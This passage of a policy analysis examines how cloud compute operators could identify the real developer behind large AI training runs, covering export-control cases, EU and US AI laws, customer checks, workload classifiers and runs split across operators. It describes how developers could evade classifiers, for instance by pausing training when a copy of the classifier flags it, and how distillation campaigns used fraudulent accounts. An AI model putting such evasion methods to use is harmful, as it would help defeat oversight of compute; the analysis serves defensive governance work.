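The listing also does not name Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Indonesia, Australia and the United States. If the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, it will presumably cover the Indonesian and Australian companies, but not the American one.

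Before November 23, even a working Affiliates Rule would not have covered Megaspeed, since there is no sign that a listed party owned half of it. An exporter would have needed another reason to stop. US investigators found one in 2024, when Megaspeed had been an official Nvidia partner for months.

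## How a compute operator could identify the developer

An operator can know who owns its customer without knowing whose model its computers are training. The remote access rule covers computing supplied "for" a restricted company, so a data center abroad may now need a licence because of a party that owns no part of its customer. To find that party, the operator first has to decide what makes someone the developer.

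### Owning, paying, directing and receiving

The developer is the party that decides on a training run, directs it and receives the result. The developer usually also pays the bill and owns the account, but another party can do either.

Suppose a pension fund owns Company K, which rents the chips. An investment firm pays K's bill in return for a share of later sales. Engineers from a research lab choose the training data, start the job and repair it when it fails. A robot maker ordered the model and will get the weights. An ownership chart leads to the pension fund, the bank transfers lead to the investment firm, the log-ins lead to the lab, and the delivery of the weights leads to the robot maker.

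The fund and the investor make the run possible, but neither is the developer. The operator should probably treat both the robot maker and the lab as developers, because the robot maker decided on the model and will receive it, while the lab directs the work. If a government's rule is meant to keep capable models away from certain parties, the government should care most about the robot maker. The lab matters more if the rule is meant to make training safe, because the lab makes the daily decisions.

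Ownership and payment are still good evidence of who the developer is, because few people would spend $138 million, the estimated price of Company X's order, on a model that someone else would keep.

### How AI laws define the developer

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. If the robot maker sold the model in Europe under its own brand, the robot maker would be the provider, not the lab.

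This definition works well for contractors but poorly for secret projects, since a developer that keeps its model off the EU market isn't a provider. The Commission does count some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if the model is essential to a service that the company sells to others. Timing is less of a problem, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of X's 10^26 FLOP run, so the duty can begin before training ends.

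A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If D took over X's finished model and refined it with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that alone would not make D a provider, but D could still be one because it ordered the original.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer by its role in training, as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law doesn't define "initiated". The lab in the example trained the model, the robot maker arguably initiated the training by ordering it, and K might count as well because the job ran in its account. X's planned run is exactly 10^26 FLOP, which doesn't exceed the threshold. But the count includes later fine-tuning by the developer,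 so almost any further training would take it over.

SB 53 also has a control test. It defines an "affiliate" as anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries, and it sets no ownership percentage. The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that together with its affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year.

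Suppose X had revenues of $5 million and D had $600 million. If D controls X, X is a large frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model. D doesn't become a frontier developer just by being X's affiliate; it must have trained the model or initiated the training itself. A big company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by training through a small subsidiary, but the affiliate test doesn't establish which of them is behind the run.

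New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies these definitions. It also defines "person" to include a group acting in concert, which might allow the state to treat the lab and the robot maker as one developer.

The New York law adds an ownership filing. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held large developer must list every person or entity that beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50 percent. X would have to list H, and probably also D and F, whose multiplied stakes are 25 and 15 percent. D would stay on the list for five years after selling the shares. X would have to disclose much more than it would on a US bank's form, but the law covers only models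 that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The civil penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $90,000 over X's whole run.

These laws impose duties on developers, not compute operators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down training, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

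### Two proposals for compute operators

Much of the thinking about what operators could check comes from two papers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose a scheme based on the duties of banks. When a customer's use of computing exceeds a threshold, the operator would identify the customer and its owners, ask about the purpose, watch for changes in use and report high-risk customers to the government.

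*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and seven co-authors, gave operators four roles: securing the models they host, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules. They also interviewed six commercial providers and looked at what such firms already record. Later research has concentrated on measuring what the chips are doing. The identity checks seem to have been tested far less, and nobody appears to have repeated the shell-company experiments with cloud providers.

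### Checks before signing

The operator would check the ownership chart first because this takes little work and may settle who the developer is. Egan and Heim propose that the operator collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and the birth dates, nationalities and identity numbers of the beneficial owners, and compare these with government registers.

A definition of beneficial owner taken from the rule for FinCEN's registry might let a company name only its managers. The compute operator should ask for every company and person in the ownership chain, and the percentage each holds, following each branch until it ends in natural persons. For very small shareholders, it could accept just a list of names.

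Each link then needs its own evidence, such as X's shareholder record from the Singapore company register and a certificate from H's registered agent. A chart that X's lawyer drew and signed is a useful index to these documents, but it can't replace them.

Next, X should show where the $138 million came from, tracing it back past its own account to a loan agreement, a share sale or past profits. If an investor supplied the money, the operator should ask where the investor got it. Egan and Heim suggest that a customer who can't explain its funding could lose access. OFAC's case against IPI Partners supports giving this check a lot of weight, since IPI's employees knew that the money came from Suleiman Kerimov, as Jenner & Block recount.

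The operator should also check whether the order fits the company's size. If X has twelve employees and revenues of $5 million, the operator should ask it to explain a $138 million order. X may have a good explanation, since AI start-ups do raise large sums before they earn anything. But a real developer can also name the engineers who will run the job and describe what they have trained before.

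A front company might find questions about earlier experiments even harder to answer. Egan and Heim note that developers try out and refine a model as they go, so their total use of computing could be two to four times what the training itself needs. X has asked for only enough for one run. Either someone did the preparatory work elsewhere, or X is about to spend $138 million on an untested training method. The operator can ask where the experiments ran, who paid for them and who has the results. A front company could invent answers, but it would have to invent months of technical records too, and one of the operator's engineers could probably tell that they were fake.

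Finally, the contract should require X to name the developer and should define "developer", because otherwise X could truthfully name itself. It should also require X to state who decided on the run, who will direct it, who will receive the weights and whether anyone else will use the capacity, and to report any change within a few days.

A contractor with nothing to hide will name D in the contract, which no ownership rule would have required it to do. If the customer lies, the operator can end the contract over the false statement without proving who owns whom. An official may also be able to use the false statement, as Singapore's investigation of possible false declarations in the Megaspeed case suggests.

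For an order of this size, the operator could also commission an outside report on the customer and its owners, as banks do for their riskiest clients. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests this for cases where someone with ample resources is trying to hide.

### Checks during the run

Once the job has started, the operator has evidence that no bank or registry has. The table lists records that an operator normally keeps or could keep without reading the customer's files.

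| Record | What it may show | How a customer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and log-ins | Who administers the cluster, and from where | Borrowed accounts, or connections through a server in another country |
| Requests for technical help | Who understands the job | The customer's staff pass messages back and forth |
| Payments | Who is funding the run | An intermediary pays |
| Network traffic | Where data comes from and where weights go | The customer relays the files through its own server |
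| Chip use and power | Whether the job looks like large-scale training | The customer disguises the job and loses speed |

According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers already collect IP addresses, device types, time zones and language settings, but customers can fake much of this. Billing records are far more reliable because the operator produces them itself. They show how many chips a customer had and for how long, but not who used them.

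The operator may learn more from requests for help than from log-ins. Hardware in a cluster of 32,000 chips breaks down often, and someone has to decide quickly whether to restart the job or change it. If X's engineers always take several hours to answer a question, the people who understand the job probably work somewhere else. They could work for a legitimate consultancy, but X should already have named it under the contract.

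The operator needs to check who pays each invoice. If X paid for the first month itself and an unknown company in Dubai pays for the second, the answer X gave before signing no longer explains where the money comes from.

The weights are the hardest thing to follow. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and each takes two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, and on a connection of 10 gigabits per second the transfer takes

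(2 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. The file will normally be encrypted, so the operator sees its size and destination but not its contents. A transfer like this may still stand out, because large training runs exchange little data with the outside world while they are under way. Egan and Heim count large data flows to or from a country of concern as a sign of risk.

The finished weights leave only after the run is over, though, so the operator could ask X in advance where they will go and require X to announce any large transfer. It should do the same for checkpoints, the copies of the partly trained model that engineers save during training, because the last one before the end is nearly as good as the finished model.

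### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means working out what kind of job is running without reading the customer's code or data. The crudest method is arithmetic on the billing record. X's chips can perform at most

32,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 operations

in 90 days, so X cannot exceed that figure whatever it does with them. For customers whose use grows over time, Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers either stay far below a frontier threshold or plan to cross it from the start.

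A big rented cluster could also be running inference, which means using a finished model to answer questions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the number of chips, steady use near their top speed, and particular patterns of communication between them as typical signs of training. The format of the numbers is a poor guide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large language models in 8-bit formats, although some people expect training to need more precise numbers than inference.

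In 2024 the evidence on automatic classification was promising but limited. *Governing Through the Cloud* cited classifiers with about 95 percent accuracy, but warned that researchers had generated most of the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. It also warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) provides the best newer evidence. Rahman and Tajdari read nine standard measurements from Nvidia chips once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these reveals the model or the data, and reading them doesn't slow the job. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work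 with 98.2 percent accuracy. It identified 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work.

They then tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise, such as training in short bursts, imitating cryptocurrency mining or mixing training into inference. They developed these over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each one. To imitate an evader with a new idea, they tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on all the others. Excluding attackers who had studied the classifier, it was right 95.2 percent of the time on average. Disguised training spread over several chips was the easiest to detect, with at least 99.6 percent caught.

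The evader did best with a copy of the classifier. One trick was to run the copy alongside the job and pause training whenever the copy started to flag the job. The retrained classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of jobs that used new tricks of this kind. An operator should therefore keep its classifier secret and update it.

There is a physical reason to expect detection to hold up. After a model processes a piece of text, training needs a second step to work out how to adjust the weights, and this takes about twice as much computation as the first. For the same amount of text, training therefore uses roughly three times the energy of inference. A developer can hide this only by doing other work alongside. In one disguise, Rahman and Tajdari mixed each portion of training with up to 20 portions of inference. If the portions are of equal size, the total work rises to

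(3 + 20) ÷ 3 ≈ 7.7 times

the training alone. For X, this would turn a bill of $138 million into one of about $1 billion, unless it had a real use for the inference.

These results have limits that matter for X. The largest tests used eight chips, so the results may not hold for a cluster of 32,000, although more chips also mean more communication for an evader to disguise. The classifier also needs accurate measurements. A normal cloud customer can't alter them, because the operator controls the underlying software. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole machine and may control that software, and could then supply false readings. The operator would have to rely on external measurements, such as the power going into each rack.

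*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as developers put more computing into running and adapting models.

False alarms are a problem even at today's accuracy. Suppose an operator hosts 1,000 large jobs that their owners describe as something other than training, and 10 of these descriptions are false. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag about 10 hidden training runs and about 30 honestly described jobs, so three in four alarms would be wrong. The operator can raise the threshold for an alarm and accept more misses. It could also call the customer after each alarm, which takes little effort for 40 calls, but automatic reports to a government would be much harder to justify.

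Classification adds almost nothing in X's case. X has openly ordered a training run, so the classifier would only confirm that it is training. The chips draw the same power whether the weights will go to X or to D. The method is useful against customers who lie about what they are doing, and they are probably hiding other things as well.

### Questions, refusal and reporting

If a customer gives a bad answer before signing, the operator can decline to reserve the chips until it gets a better one. Once the run has begun, the operator can ask for an explanation, reduce the capacity, pause the job or close the account. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a cloud provider can restrict access, while a chip seller has no direct control over where the chips go after the sale.

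Pausing X's job would leave about $1.5 million of computing idle each day, so the contract has to specify in advance who bears that cost. Without such a clause, an operator with a reasonable suspicion may wait weeks before acting. The operator should stop outgoing transfers first, because closing the account achieves little if the customer has already copied a checkpoint.

Outside sanctions cases, reporting is less settled, because the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on reporting large training runs seems never to have become a final rule. An operator can still report to BIS voluntarily, but its contract should allow this, because the customer could otherwise accuse it of breaching confidentiality.

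### How operators differ from banks

Banks have to watch millions of accounts, while an operator has so few customers of X's size that a person can read every document. The operator also sees part of what the customer does with the product, whereas a bank that makes a cash loan may never learn how the borrower spent the money.

In other ways the operator is worse off. If it sells to a reseller, the log-ins and payments it sees may all be the reseller's. Egan and Heim propose that the operator investigate anyone to whom the customer sublets, but to do that it needs a contract that obliges the reseller to ask its own customers the same questions and pass back their answers. In a bare-metal rental, the operator can't see most of what happens inside the machines.

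Operators have also promised their customers confidentiality and built technology to provide it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and offer "confidential computing", which keeps the data unreadable to the provider even while the chips are processing it.

The most serious difference between banks and compute operators may be commercial interest. A bank earns little from any one account, but an operator that turns X away loses $138 million in sales, perhaps to a competitor that asks fewer questions, and the salesperson loses a commission. Banks didn't behave well under much weaker temptation. Egan and Heim recall that US regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty. There is little reason to expect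 cloud providers to do better unless a regulator sometimes checks their files. Someone outside the sales team should also have the power to refuse a customer.

### Privacy and cost

Some critics think identity checks in the cloud conflict with privacy law. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, for this objection.

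Lu argues that the US government can probably require operators to report objective facts, such as how much computing a customer used and for how long. Forcing operators to open encrypted data could be an unconstitutional search, and forcing them to write decryption tools could violate their freedom of speech. Lu criticises the 2024 Commerce proposal on this ground. It would have required providers to report models that might be able to help cyberattacks, but it didn't explain how to judge that, so providers might have had to look at customers' data.

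Identifying the developer stays mostly on the safe side of Lu's line, because share registers, loan agreements, invoices and chip measurements contain no training data. Recording named engineers' nationalities and where they log in from is riskier. It affects individuals who may have no say in the order, and an operator could easily start treating every Chinese engineer as a suspect. The operator should keep these records only for the very largest orders and should not treat nationality alone as evidence of who the developer is.

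Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove a fact about a job, such as how much computing it used, without showing the operator anything else. But *Governing Through the Cloud* found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in real data centers. A proof about the job also would not show who receives the weights later.

Cost is a weaker objection at this scale. US financial institutions spent about $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, according to an estimate cited by Egan and Heim, but they spread it over very many customers. If investigating X took 300 hours of professional work at $300 an hour, plus $50,000 for an outside report, the total would be $140,000, or about 0.1 percent of the order. The same work would be disproportionate for a university group renting 50 chips for a week, so the checks need a high threshold.

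### Running the checks on Company X

If X answers honestly, the ownership chart reveals D first. The operator asks X for its shareholders and finds H, asks H for its shareholders and finds D, and finds D on a government list. If that list is OFAC's, a US operator can stop investigating, because X is blocked too.

If D is on the Entity List instead, the operator can't conclude much from the ownership chart while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. It knows that D owns part of X but still has to find out who the developer is. If the money came from X's small investors, the engineers have worked at X for years, and nobody outside X will get the weights, then X is the developer and D is only a distant shareholder. If D lent X the $138 million and D's engineers hold the administrator accounts, D is the developer, and would be even if it owned no shares.

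D can also try to stay hidden. The table shows which check would probably reveal it first.

| What D has done | First check likely to reveal D |
|---|---|
| Kept its shares in H, which names its owners | Ownership chart |
| Sold its shares in H but lent X the money | Source of funds |
| Sold its shares, paid through intermediaries and supplied the engineers | Questions about staff and earlier experiments, or log-ins during the run |
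| Hired X, which has its own engineers and money, and which admits the arrangement | The contract's duty to name the developer |
| Hired X, which has its own engineers and money, and which lies | Perhaps the transfer of the weights, or nothing |

D's sale of one percentage point of H took X outside OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, but it would not affect any of these checks, because D would still appear on the ownership chart with 49 percent of H.

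The last row is the hardest case for the operator, because X would have real staff, clean accounts and a believable plan, and would need to tell only one lie. If X copies the weights to its own server in Singapore and sends them to D a month later, the operator's records will show a customer downloading its own model.

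## Training runs split across customers and operators

An operator can check a customer thoroughly and still miss a large training run if that customer is doing only part of it. Rules on large runs usually apply above a threshold of total computation or chip capacity. If a developer splits its run across several companies and operators, each operator may see only a customer whose computing use is too small to report.

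Banks face a similar problem with cash. A US bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day "by, or on behalf of, one person", so it adds up deposits that several people make for the same customer. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is itself a crime, called structuring. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* counts 1.25 million suspicious activity reports about structuring, out of 4.8 million in all. But a bank can add up only the deposits it sees, and a customer can also deposit cash at other banks.

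### Three customers at 40 percent

OFAC adds up the stakes of several owners in one company. For a split run, someone has to add up the computing used by several companies that work for one developer. This is harder because a developer's computing has no fixed total. A company's shares always come to 100 percent, so a provider that has traced 80 percent of H's shares knows that 20 percent is missing. An operator can know exactly how much computing its own customers use without knowing whether the developer is using more elsewhere.

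Suppose a law requires operators to report any customer that uses 10^26 FLOP. Developer D wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and divides the work equally among X, Y and Z, each of which rents from a different operator. Let u(c, o) be the computing that customer c uses at operator o, as a fraction of the threshold. D's total is

Σ u(c, o) = 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2,

summed over every customer that works for D and every operator. Each operator sees only one term, 0.4. Even the early warning that Egan and Heim propose at 50 percent of a threshold wouldn't go off.

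Now suppose the three operators pool their records. H owns half of X and all of Y, while Z is an independent contractor. X pays its own bill, but one finance company pays the bills for Y and Z. D's engineers administer all three accounts.

| Customers grouped by | Customers joined | Largest total | Unrelated customers this could also join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 40% | None |
| Common owner | X and Y | 80% | Rival start-ups in which one fund has large stakes |
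| Payer | Y and Z | 80% | Companies that use the same lender or purchasing agent |
| Administrator | X, Y and Z | 120% | Clients of the same engineering consultancy |
| Owner or payer | X, Y and Z | 120% | All those in the owner and payer rows, and anyone linked to them in turn |

Grouping by owner works here even if nobody has heard of D, because H is enough to connect X and Y.

The links in the last row are enough to identify the whole run without log-in records, because Y shares an owner with X and a payer with Z. But such links can also connect unrelated companies. If the finance company also pays for a university laboratory, and the laboratory uses the same consultancy as 30 other customers, a body that followed every link would put 34 customers in one group. It could instead connect two customers only if they share at least two things. X and Y share an owner and administrators, and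 Y and Z share a payer and administrators, so D's three customers would still be grouped together. The laboratory would be left out because it shares only a payer with Y and Z.

Even if X, Y and Z are correctly grouped, their combined computing may not amount to a reportable run. California's SB 53 counts the computing that goes into one model, and the three might be training separate models, each at 40 percent of the threshold. A total of 120 percent therefore justifies asking how the jobs are related, but doesn't establish that D has crossed the threshold. A rule on capacity avoids this difficulty because it applies regardless of how many models the chips are training.

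### Linking accounts in practice

The best recent evidence on linking accounts concerns access to finished models, not rented chips. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts made more than 16 million exchanges, or fewer than 700 each on average, so a per-account limit would probably have caught little.

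In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found accounts with shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which in some cases helped confirm who was behind a campaign.

The report also shows the danger of grouping accounts too broadly. One proxy service, which resold access to the models, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaign's requests with those of unrelated customers. Someone who grouped accounts by proxy service would have attributed all that traffic to one developer.

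These are Anthropic's findings about its competitors, and it doesn't publish an error rate. Anthropic could also study the content of the requests, while a compute operator normally can't study a customer's training data. But with orders as large as 13,000 chips, operators would have only a few to compare, rather than 24,000 accounts, so they could look at contracts and funding as well as payment details and timing.

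### What the remote access rule adds up

Under the remote access rule, linked data centers count together toward the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the link can be purely digital.

This prevents an operator from dividing one large cluster into several small ones on paper. It does less about a customer who divides an order. If a Shanghai developer rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, it has

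3 × 700 × 15,800 ≈ 33 million TPP,

or nearly three times the threshold, while each operator stays below it. BIS could argue that a training run across the three sites links them, because the sites exchange updates and hold copies of the same model. But the definition of linked data centers seems to have been written for operators that connect their own facilities. Each of the three would also need "knowledge" of what the others were supplying before it needed a licence.

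The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let exporters send each recipient a limited number of chips under a licence exception. Mondaq's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* gives the limit as 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year to any one ultimate consignee, or about 1,700 H100s. A buyer couldn't have increased its allowance by ordering from several exporters, but it might have done so by setting up several consignees, unless BIS treated them as one.

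### How far a run can spread

This matters mainly because a large run does not have to take place in one building. In ordinary training, the chips exchange their adjustments to the model at every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods, many of them versions of an algorithm called DiLoCo, let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

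The largest training runs over the ordinary internet are still small. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, put them at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models. The computing used in these runs had grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI judged that such projects were unlikely to assemble enough computing for a frontier run this decade.

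Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a two-hundredth of California's 10^26. If such runs grew twentyfold a year, they would pass the EU threshold in about a year and California's in less than two. But Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI had already given, so it is not evidence that the growth has continued.

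A model's parameter count can be a misleading measure of progress. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported in *DiLoCoX* that their method could train a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection with negligible loss of quality. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so a training run for a model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP only after about 16 trillion tokens. A shorter demonstration can show that the method works without coming near a legal threshold.

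D's plan is less demanding, because it uses three professional data centers. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect on the model as dividing the computing by 1.5. If the loss grows at a steady rate as the number of sites multiplies, three sites cost a factor of

1.5^(ln 3 ÷ ln 8) ≈ 1.24.

D's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would then produce a model about as good as one trained in a single place with 0.97 × 10^26. Because the legal threshold is set in operations, not model quality, D would be over it with a model that a developer at one site could have trained just below it. The loss may be smaller in practice. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of distributed methods, notes that they work better as models grow and have beaten ordinary training in certain settings.

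Large developers also have legitimate reasons to split a run. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that divides the chips into groups that don't wait for one another, so a broken chip delays only its own group. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, the chips spent 40 percent of their time on useful work as a single group and 86 percent when divided into 16 groups. In real experiments, which used only thousands of chips, the models were about as good as with standard training. In another article, *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a run split across a dozen sites to avoid limits on local electricity supply, but expects developers to build bigger single sites first. If split runs become normal, regulators can't treat splitting as suspicious in itself.

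Rahman concludes from a model of training costs that a determined developer could exceed the compute thresholds in current laws while keeping every cluster below any size proposed for registration. The estimates extrapolate far beyond published experiments and become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed, and tracking chips in a registry. A registry seems especially useful here, because splitting a run wastes computing and so takes more chips. But for rented chips, it would identify the operator that owns them, and someone would still have to add up computing use across customers.

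### How banks share suspicions

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets US financial institutions share information with one another to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity, and protects them from liability for doing so. *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, a compliance vendor's guide by Berkovic, lists four conditions: the institution must register with FinCEN, check that the other party has registered too, share for a permitted purpose and keep the information confidential.

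Typically, one bank asks another about a customer whose payments look odd. The second bank checks its own records and may answer or file a suspicious activity report, but it has no duty to reply. Neither bank may reveal that it has filed a report, though they can discuss the transactions behind it.

On June 12, 2026, FinCEN issued guidance confirming that banks may share suspicions of fraud with one another in real time. *Patriot Act 'Safe Harbor' Covers Fraud* (2026) mentions surveillance video and IP addresses among the things they can exchange. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* notes that no court has tested whether the law covers fraud, so the guidance may not reassure every bank.

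Banks don't use the system much. According to FinCEN, about 65,480 suspicious activity reports mentioned section 314(b) in fiscal year 2025, or 1.4 percent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because banks don't have to mention it. FinCEN had more than 7,200 institutions registered that year, and its *Information Sharing Insights* reported over 7,000 participants at the end of 2019.

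Berkovic blames small compliance staffs, slow email exchanges and unanswered requests. Examiners have also been more willing to criticise a bank for sharing information badly than for not sharing it. Compute operators would have the same reasons to stay out, and would also fear losing a large customer.

### An equivalent for compute operators

Operators would need legal protection before sharing customer information. Section 314(b) covers institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programs, and cloud providers aren't among them. An operator that told a competitor about X's order could breach its contract, so a new law would have to specify what operators may share and for what purpose.

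They would also need a common way to identify customers. Legal Entity Identifiers alone wouldn't be enough, because X, Y and Z would have three different codes, so each record would have to give a standard identifier for the developer named in the contract, the owners, the payer and the organisation that administers the account.

Finally, a central body would have to keep the totals. Section 314(b) relies on one bank becoming suspicious and knowing whom to ask, but each of D's operators sees only 40 percent of the threshold and has no reason to ask anyone. A central body could add up routine reports from all the operators and contact them only when a group's total came near the threshold.

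Reporting would probably have to be compulsory. If half of all operators took part and D chose three at random, the chance that all three were members would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent.

Any two of them would show a total of only 80 percent. D would hardly choose at random, either.

The body would also need reports on customers well below the threshold. If operators reported every customer above 10 percent of the threshold, D would have to split the run among at least 11 customers to reach it without a report. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, operators would report customers who used more than 10^25 FLOP. That is about 3,200 of X's chips for 90 days, which would cost about $14 million, so the rule would affect few university groups.

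Under a companion program, section 314(a), law enforcement agencies send names through FinCEN, and financial institutions must search their records for them. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. BIS could use a similar process to ask every operator about D, H and F. This would work only once BIS suspected D, but a body that kept totals might notice D before anyone knew its name.

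If D's three operators were in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, each country's regulator would see 40 percent. Financial intelligence units already exchange information through the Egmont Group, and FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign counterparts in fiscal year 2025. Compute regulators would need a similar arrangement, and they would have to share routine totals as well as answer requests about suspects.

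### Competition and privacy

The competition objection is serious, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also develop AI models. They could learn a good deal about a rival's next model from a record of who ordered how many chips and for which months. Operators could also use shared records to coordinate prices or to refuse the same customers. An independent body would reduce these risks if it kept the orders to itself and told each operator only that one of its customers needed a closer look.

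The totals pose little privacy risk, but the links between customers can involve individuals. Records of administrators would show where named engineers work and when they change jobs. The body could usually collect only the employer's name and ask for individuals' names when a group came near the threshold. It would still hold a list of who is training large models and where, which foreign intelligence services would want.

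Mistakes would be harder to correct. Section 314(b) protects a bank that doesn't tell customers it has shared information about them. If a compute body worked the same way, a start-up could lose its chips mid-run because it shared a lender with D, and never learn why. The body could tell the start-up which companies it had been grouped with and let it object. But it would have to give Y and Z the same notice, and D would then know which payer to replace.
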